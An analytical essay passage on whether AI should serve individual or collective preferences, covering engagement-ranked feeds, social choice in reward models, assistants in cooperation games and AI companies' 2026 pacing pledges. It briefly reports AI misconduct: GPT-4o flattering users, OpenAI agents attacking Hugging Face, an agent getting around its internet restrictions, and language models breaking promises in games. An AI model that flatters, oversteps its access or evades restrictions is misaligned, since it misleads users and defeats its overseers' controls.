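Some people use a platform more than they want to for reasons unrelated to other users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare them to a party guest who has absentmindedly eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl, assuming the guest wants more, may be doing what the guest hoped to avoid.

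In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side and looks at one item after another. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability *q*. The impulsive side wants another item with probability *p*, and when it does, the user carries on regardless. Each item is worth *v* on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and it takes up time worth *W*. On average, a visit then gives:

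items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

gain per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is five-sixths. A platform then makes its content more and more compulsive without making it any better:

| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Items per visit | Gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.857 | 12 | 0 |
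| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Visits double in length while the user's gain falls to nothing, and then the user suddenly quits. Better content can also lengthen visits. A user with no impulsive side and *q* at 0.9 looks at 10 items and gains 10. A visit of 10 items can be worth 10 or 2 to the user, and the company can't tell which from its length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy. It fails them because it misreads their behavior, and would do so even without a profit motive.

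In this model, the reflective side still decides whether to visit, so a person who keeps coming back at least doesn't lose by it. Person B doesn't have that protection, because B could think it over for a week, choose with perfect self-control and still log in. Letting people set up their feeds at leisure, or asking which posts they were glad to have seen, can correct for impulse, but it doesn't reveal what B would want everyone to do, because each person still answers only for themselves.

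### What ranking by engagement does

Milli and colleagues tested whether a feed that ranks posts by expected engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension. It collected the top ten tweets from their usual feed, which Twitter ranked by engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

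The tweets in the engagement feed were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and showed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Readers also felt somewhat worse about the opposing side after reading them. Participants said they wanted to see the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Time spent and stated wishes therefore conflicted for political tweets but roughly agreed for tweets in general. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

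The researchers then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Individual ratings probably have this weakness because a reader who enjoys an insult to opponents can rate it highly, and the opponents have no say. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed became no more one-sided. The preference for less hostility came from their rule, not from readers' ratings. They also cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that platforms amplify divisive content and should not. That answer is closer to an endorsed rule than a rating is, because it concerns what everyone sees.

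Later experiments have changed people's actual feeds, including one on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the experiment randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. This is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following those accounts after the algorithm was off. A system that learns from whom people follow is therefore partly learning from the effects of earlier recommendations, even though following an account looks like a deliberate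 choice.

Other work suggests that companies could reduce some of the harm with little loss to themselves. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ranking methods with the platforms' default among 9,386 adults recruited in 2024, and reports less polarization without lower engagement. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalizing a ranking and rewarding engagement together increased polarization.

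Field experiments like these change the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others keep theirs. Companies' own tests usually do the same. Such tests can miss effects that arise only when everyone's feed changes. For example, authors might stop writing furious posts if those posts no longer spread. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. There is good evidence that engagement is a flawed measure of what individuals value, but it doesn't show which ranking they would choose for everyone.

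### Should AI serve what people choose?

Critics have made a wider case against behavior as the target for AI, based partly on Sen's argument that a choice may be a poor guide to a person's welfare or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel considers several things an AI system could serve, including a user's instructions, revealed preferences, interests and moral values. He grants that a system can observe revealed preferences. But people sometimes choose what harms themselves or others, and some want little because they have never been offered much. They also seldom face the emergencies in which a system would most need guidance. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and suggests a veil of ignorance as one way to find them.

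Gabriel's objections concern faults in people's preferences and situations in which nobody has observed people's behavior. The two-person example adds a separate problem, which is that an observer can't recover Person B's preferences from B's choices even if those preferences are well informed, stable and considerate.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that developers shouldn't align AI systems to people's preferences, even if the systems could measure them perfectly. It argues that a ranking of outcomes can't capture everything people value, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. It proposes that developers instead hold each system to standards that suit its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For an AI tutor, those people might be parents, students and teachers. A parent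 who buys a subscription but would prefer that no child had one could say so in the negotiation, whereas the company's records would show only a sale. But the negotiators would still need to find out what the people they represent want, and a well-organized group could hold out for standards that favor it.

Behavior is more plentiful than these alternatives and harder to fake. A system that overrides people's choices because of a theory about what they really want may be badly wrong. If a designer hears B's complaints, assumes that everyone is trapped and shuts the platform down, A loses 5. The system should treat the missing information as unknown until better evidence is available.

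Doubts about ratings grew after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Better ratings might have prevented this problem, since the update failed users even as individuals, but they would not have helped with a collective action gap.

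Developers now also publish standards for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These resemble the standards Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, except that the companies write them largely without negotiating with the people affected.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, extends the criticism to institutions and argues that utility functions and preference rankings are poor at modeling collective goods. This goes a little too far, because the function *u*(*x*, *X*) from the student experiment includes what everyone else does and represents B's predicament exactly. Estimating that function is difficult, however, because it requires evidence from people who were choosing, or at least judging, what everyone would do.

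## Giving AI systems evidence about collective preferences

An AI system could learn about collective preferences from people's answers to questions about rules, their paid choices over group outcomes, their experience of trials that change their whole community, and their public deliberation. In all four, people choose or judge what everyone will do. Each costs more than recording clicks, and each can be manipulated in its own way.

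### Four sources of evidence

Answers to questions about rules are the easiest evidence to collect. A company that already asks users which of two answers they prefer could also ask which answer everyone's assistant should give. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which is separate from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, asked 51 people to compare two constitutions, the written principles that some companies use to train their models. Participants said which they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. People don't have to act on such answers, which may not even reflect a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that most people agree with abstract principles such as "respect autonomy", possibly without having seriously considered them, and that "AI should be honest" may get a different level of support from "AI should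 not deceive users". Whoever writes the question can therefore steer the result, and an organized group can flood an open survey. Asking both versions exposes loaded wording, and drawing respondents at random keeps organized groups out.

Paid choices over group outcomes, such as those in the campus study of TikTok, measure how much people want a collective change. They are expensive if researchers carry out the change. The average TikTok user wanted $39 to quit for four weeks when researchers were asking others to quit too, so paying 7,000 users on one campus would cost about $273,000. If researchers never carry out the change, later participants will learn not to believe them. As in the campus study, some answers may be expressive, because each is so unlikely to affect the outcome. Prices also give more weight to richer people, who can more easily turn down $60.

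A trial that changes a whole community shows what happens to users and non-users together. A company could change the ranking of every feed in 20 towns, leave 20 others alone, and then let residents vote on whether to keep the change. Unlike a test on scattered users, this could detect changes in what authors write. But neighbors resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers. With *m* participants in each town and a correlation of ρ between people in the same town, the effective sample size is the total number of participants divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If each of the 40 towns has 500 participants and the correlation is 0.05, the 20,000 participants provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. The company could also cheat by picking towns that it expects to respond well, or by stopping while the results look good, so it should publish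 the towns and dates beforehand.

Public deliberation shows what people accept after hearing each other's reasons, which may differ from what nonparticipants would say. It takes each participant hours, and whoever picks the participants, briefing material or questions can influence the outcome. Language models could make it faster. The Habermas machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts a group statement from members' private opinions and revises it after they criticize it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites evidence that people can see a consensus reached with AI mediation as clearer and less biased. But an AI mediator could bias a draft toward its developer's views without anyone noticing, so members should be able to choose a text that people wrote.

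### Serving the operator or society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two ways a system could use such evidence. Under direct alignment, it pursues the goals of its operator (whoever runs it), regardless of how this affects others. Under social alignment, it pursues society's goals and takes account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement and changes nothing when he learns that it increases political polarization. The system does what Mark wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

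An assistant that tells each household in the smoky town to keep its stove is directly aligned with that household but ignores an externality, the smoke. Korinek and Balwit ask a system to strike the balance that society would choose, not to eliminate every harm to others. They are too optimistic in writing that one can translate back and forth between a person's goals and actions, since persons A and B act alike but want different things.

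Society also rarely has a complete ranking of its options. Even if every voter is consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any method of combining individual rankings will sometimes fail to produce a consistent one if it meets a few modest conditions and doesn't let one person decide. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that a system follow only the comparisons that people generally agree on, which give a partial ordering.

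Suppose 100 residents of the smoky town compare a ban with free heaters, a ban without them, and no ban. Ninety-five prefer the ban with heaters to no ban, 92 prefer it to the ban without heaters, and they split evenly over the other two options. If the standard is 90 percent agreement, a system advising the council can recommend the ban with heaters. If the council can't afford the heaters, neither remaining option meets the standard, so the system can't recommend either. Sometimes people who disagree about a rule still agree that everyone should be free to choose, and a system can act on that. Otherwise, people have to settle the question through politics before a system can act.

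This standard is hard to meet. Support for a campus shutdown among TikTok users and for cage-free eggs among California voters fell far short of 90 percent, though support among workers in the Taft-Hartley ballots exceeded it. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups usually agree on less. A system that followed their rule would seldom impose an unwanted ban, but it would leave most collective action gaps open until a legislature or referendum closed them.

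### Combining views that conflict

When people disagree, the method of combining their preferences can decide who gets their way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the mathematics of group decisions implies for training on people's ratings. With enough data and no limits on the model, a reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

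Suppose 100 parents compare three options for AI in homework. Sixty rank a ban first, limits second and no rule last. The other 40 rank limits first, no rule second and a ban last.

| Rule | Prefer it to a ban | Prefer it to limits | Prefer it to no rule | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Limits | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| No rule | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Limits win because no parent ranks them last, although 60 parents prefer the ban. But before training, developers often replace each split vote with a single label for the majority's choice. The result then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins, so the ban wins because it wins both of its contests. Whether 40 families lose AI altogether would depend on a data-cleaning step that no parent has heard of.

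Duplicate options can change the result too. If someone adds three reworded copies of the ban, and parents split evenly between the copies, the ban's Borda score falls to 54 percent and the score for limits falls to 52 percent. The ban now wins, though nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer. A developer can give less weight to answers that closely resemble each other, but then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

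Halpern and colleagues also describe how a reward model that has to score everything with one limited set of parameters can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

It is also easy to lose information about how strongly people feel. Suppose one rule is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, so a designer who wants to protect the people who do worse under the second rule might multiply the values instead. For one person from each half, the products are 4 and 3, so the first rule scores higher. One comparison from each person can't show whether a population is indifferent or evenly divided, because both give the same split of answers. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough.

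When majority preferences form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a maximal lottery avoids picking an arbitrary winner. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no alternative beats the mixture on average. This works better for answers that can vary between conversations than for a school rule. Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. These methods accommodate disagreement about answers, but they can't supply a common rule. If each family's assistant follows that family's wishes, parents who would give up AI only if everyone did still face the same problem. No method of combining votes can recover what parents think of a rule if nobody asked them about it.

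### Public input into models' principles

Developers have already asked the public how models should behave. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans about AI risks. According to its report, *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, a weaker commitment than agreeing to follow them.

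*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by researchers at the same nonprofit and Anthropic, came closer to asking people about rules. Participants proposed guidelines for AI and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them into a constitution, and trained a model on it. Compared with a baseline model, the new one showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to discuss them. But *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had investigated how well such a model follows each principle in its constitution, so voters couldn't be sure that a winning guideline had any effect.

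OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger test of reactions to outputs. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

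OpenAI says the study measured individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. A participant could like a response that helps them write a persuasive political message and still not want every campaign to have the same help. Also asking participants "Should the assistant do this for everyone who asks?" would have addressed this.

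It is unclear how much effect these exercises have had. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that developers have explored democratic governance of alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec are a partial exception, though the company chose the prompts and kept the final decision.

### Assistants inside a social dilemma

An assistant that acts for one person may face a social dilemma. In the four-player public goods game, an assistant that maximizes its user's tokens gives nothing, and one that always gives everything lets the others exploit its user. An assistant that offers to give everything if the other three do the same gets its user 32 tokens if they accept and 20 if they don't. A player who refuses the deal in the hope of free riding also ends with 20.

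The offer works only if the assistants can check and enforce each other's commitments. As with other assurance contracts, a deal that needs everyone fails if one party refuses. If such a deal is possible, an assistant should propose it before free riding. If the deal fails, the assistant shouldn't secretly sacrifice its user's money, since the user agreed only to a shared burden. Where a binding rule already exists, the assistant shouldn't help its user break it. Korinek and Balwit argue more generally that the norms binding an operator extend to the operator's AI systems.

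People sometimes cooperate more when they program a machine in advance than when they act in person. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found this with self-driving vehicles in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, and concluded that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. The benefit may come from deciding ahead rather than from using a machine. In a related study by de Melo, people acted just as fairly when they only stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

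Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed 120 or more in total, players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it.

| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
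|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

With so few groups, the differences could easily be due to chance. The programs are more informative. Of the 48 people who wrote one, about 41 percent told it to pay more when others paid too little. Only about 10 percent told it to pay more when others paid more, so "I will if others will" was a minority strategy. Making up a shortfall is sensible when one more payment may save everyone's money, as for the farmers who share a ditch, but an assistant that does so gives others a reason to pay less.

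*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 460 people in groups of four and a 50 percent risk of loss. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, groups using agents contributed more than groups of people playing for themselves. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, contributions didn't clearly differ, but groups using agents reached the target less often than groups without them, 91 percent of which succeeded. People could adjust as the target approached, while agents could only follow their instructions. Delegation also made earnings within groups more unequal.

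People may respond badly when someone lets an AI make decisions for them. In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ChatGPT made some decisions for participants, who kept the winnings. Their partners cooperated 49 percent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew ChatGPT was deciding, and 56 percent when a person was. Adapting ChatGPT to its user's stated personality didn't help. The drop in cooperation disappeared when partners couldn't tell who was deciding, which gives users a reason to hide their assistants. Participants also delegated slightly more often in that case, 41 percent of the time instead of 38.

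Being generous doesn't necessarily overcome this reluctance. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* describes an experiment with 1,152 participants that gave language models selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair models drew as much cooperation as other people did, although they sometimes broke promises made before the game.

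Models also differ in how they play when nobody tells them what to do. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each group consisted of copies of one model. Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, though it gave only half its tokens on average, while DeepSeek cooperated 64 percent of the time, Grok 16 percent and Qwen never. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found less cooperation among models that reason at length before answering. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) instead found that models contributed too much. No model stopped contributing entirely, even when the other players' fixed behavior made every contribution a loss, and two continued after the outcome was settled, which would have wasted their users' money.

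These differences could create another social dilemma. Each user may prefer an assistant that free rides, even though all users would be better off if every assistant cooperated. A company whose assistant cooperates could then lose customers to one whose assistant doesn't. Korinek and Balwit favor imposing some norms directly on AI systems, which would help here if the norms covered every company's assistants.

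### Objections to acting on collective preferences

A group can agree on something that harms outsiders. If landlords' AI assistants promise each other to raise rents as long as the others do, they solve the landlords' collective action problem at the tenants' expense. The evidence therefore has to cover the preferences of everyone a rule affects, though the more people that includes, the less they will agree on.

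A majority can also take away something that a minority values much more. If 60 people would each gain $10 from a ban and 40 would each lose $25, the ban wins the vote and leaves the group $400 worse off. Unlike a vote, paid choices would reveal this loss. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar objection to public constitutions, since principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who reject them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement. A model could then give users more freedom where a provision is contested.

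Anyone can claim to speak for the collective will. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who sets an AI system's goals according to a mistaken or outdated idea of what society wants becomes a dictator, especially if no democratic process can correct the error. In simulations, the process in *Living constitutions* held up when 50 percent of citizens were bad actors, but only on the assumption that 75 percent of the deliberative body had good intentions. Someone trying to take over the process would therefore target the selection of that body.

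Users also have a claim to make their own decisions. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment, groups with agents reached the target more often, but most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Someone who has voted for a stove ban can still ask an assistant to order firewood before the ban takes effect. The assistant should order it, and might mention that the neighbors are collecting signatures for a pledge.

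## Applying the tests to AI developers who call for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement about pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, endorsed it. The signatories and both companies kept building AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with his own plan in September. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, describes reactions to that plan ranging from "marketing ploy" to the complaint that pacing is nowhere near enough.

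### What the developers endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. The leading companies believe this may be close. The signatories add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

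The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter's wording let people sign whether or not they thought the time to intervene had come. Signing it therefore doesn't show that someone wants a slowdown, just as a household in the smoky town can sign a petition to work out how a stove ban could operate without saying that it wants the ban.

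The signatories' personal comments differ accordingly. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which comes close to endorsing a rule. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Some news coverage left out this distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) begins by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. The company statements in the same article are more careful. OpenAI agreed with "potentially" pacing development and hoped to contribute alongside other labs, while Anthropic welcomed agreement on the need for tools, including the ability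 to slow.

The clearest endorsed rule came on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so Anthropic is proposing to bind itself. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

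Amodei does not endorse a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on what others do. Anthropic's decision not to pause is therefore consistent with its chief executive's rule, and any gap between that rule and the company's conduct would concern the speed of development.

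### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic already keeps each new model out of research on its successor's capabilities for 14 days. The law Amodei wants would make everyone wait four to six times as long. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but this is the closest thing in the debate to a measured collective action gap.

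The other commitments of 2026 show a similar pattern:

| Month | Commitment | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate | Yes, it will not pause without a significant lead over competitors |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | No, but its own agents had just attacked another company |
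| September | Anthropic agrees to admit outside evaluators | No |
| September | OpenAI agrees to admit them too | It follows Anthropic's pledge |
| September | Amodei proposes limits on the rate of progress | Yes, on other companies and governments |
| September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord on policing themselves | The accord is voluntary |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | No |

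Semafor reported the February change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to admit the evaluators. They would have access much like an employee's and could check whether a company keeps its promises. Amodei left limits on speed to joint action. A company gives up less by admitting inspectors than by falling behind its rivals, so the pattern fits both people who want a common rule but fear being the only ones to follow it and people who offer whatever requires the least sacrifice.

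In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Which game the companies are in

Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, whose comment appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, describes a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it is in each company's and country's interest to accelerate as hard as possible, even if humanity would do better with a slower approach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies states rather than companies, cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that treats the race as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They argue that racing increases the risk of war and of losing control of AI so much that mutual restraint is each side's best outcome.

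The disagreement is mostly about how bad an accident would be. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of an accident that harms both is 1 percent if both slow down, 6 percent if one races and 10 percent if both race. These numbers are invented, but they show how the game changes with the cost of an accident to each company:

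| Cost of an accident | Both slow down | Race while the other slows | Slow down while the other races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 50 | −10 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 700 | 43 | 38 | −22 | −20 | Assurance game |
| 800 | 42 | 32 | −28 | −30 | Neither, since slowing down always pays |

At a cost of 700, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 29 percent likely to do the same. At 500, trusting the rival doesn't help, and only a penalty of more than 10 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that races might be in either game, or might think that accidents are not a serious risk.

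Someone who thinks the risk of disaster is small may not see a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so without any risk of disaster, both do better when both are unsafe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent. If one executive puts the risk at 5 percent and another puts it at 20, they could disagree about whether the industry needs a rule even though they have the same values.

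Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees for a different reason. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in September he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. If companies hold back dangerous models for their own reasons, they are in the bottom row of the table and don't need a common rule. But a company has stronger reasons to hold back a model that might harm its own customers than to reduce a risk it shares with the whole world.

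Companies can also be in different rows. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. It puts Amodei's September essay in this category because he wants to restrict China's access to chips while American companies slow down. In the table, this would happen if the leader lost 800 from an accident and the follower lost 500. The newspaper adds that, in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

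### What the companies' conduct shows

Perhaps each company was racing only because it wrongly thought the others opposed a slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed the July statement partly to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. By mid-September, that knowledge was widespread. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. If misjudging each other had been the only obstacle, the labs should then have slowed down.

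AI developers who called for a slowdown mostly didn't slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Misperception alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but developers could still be in an assurance game, because a public endorsement is weak assurance when nobody can check what follows. The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Like Schelling's concealed weapons, hidden training can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, which is a good argument for admitting evaluators before agreeing on limits to the pace of development.

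OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of its attitude to a common rule, because each followed an incident that gave it reason to pause whether or not it supported one. It announced the August pause after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it stopped more of its training after another agent got around its internet restrictions, and it said it would resume only with further safeguards.

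Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would be giving up nearly half of it. The actual sacrifice is smaller, since smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the company also gets better security for its own models.

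### Reputation, advantage and sincerity

Most employees risked very little by signing the July statement. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so signing may even have pleased the management there. Another 62 worked at Meta, including its chief scientist. They signed on the day that Zuckerberg called rival labs' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports, so their signatures are stronger evidence of conviction. Another 267 people signed anonymously and got no public credit, which also suggests that the letter wasn't only for show, though anonymous signatories risked the least.

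One signatory, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up that money is strong evidence that he meant what he signed. Staying at work isn't evidence that the other signatories were insincere, because one researcher's departure does very little to slow the industry.

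Skeptics have a stronger case against the companies. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) stresses that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slowdown, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing an initial public offering (IPO). His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was "*not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO*". It also argues that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for evaluators, are effective only because the state can punish banks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't.

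The timing of the share sale counts against Amodei less than it seems. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before he announced the delay. The September essay may have helped sell the shares, but the announcement came too late to do so. OpenAI did roughly what Karpf thinks a worried company would do. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that it put off its own listing this year while it continues its safety work. It may have had other reasons for waiting.

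Sacks's objection applies only partly to a law that exempts smaller companies, although a startup that reached the frontier would then face the law's costs. The general suspicion that developers call for a slowdown out of self-interest is harder to answer. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A skeptic will read this as a leader's wish to freeze the race while he is ahead. But a common rule differs from acting alone because it preserves relative positions, as a hockey helmet rule does by slowing every player equally. A leading company would therefore support such a rule whether it was sincere or self-interested. The likely opponents are also the same in both cases, since companies that are behind lose most from a freeze and are the most tempted to keep racing.

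Asking for a law also costs a company little while the law is unlikely to pass. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, notes that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Suppose a law would cost a company $5 billion and the company's support makes it one percentage point more likely to pass. Supporting it then costs $50 million on average, less than a tenth of 1 percent of what Anthropic raised. A better reputation could easily be worth that. This is the problem of expressive voting, applied to companies. Supporting the White House accord also costs little, since nobody can enforce it.

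The reprint also describes an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Such views are hard to explain as advertising because they go further than the July statement and don't flatter the employer. However, the people who run the companies may not share them.

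### The evidence that is missing

Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that bound everyone, including China, and thezvi asks him to answer this directly. He probably would not, since two of his three objections to a pause would still hold if everyone stopped. A direct answer would distinguish his objections to pausing at all from his objection to pausing while others continue.

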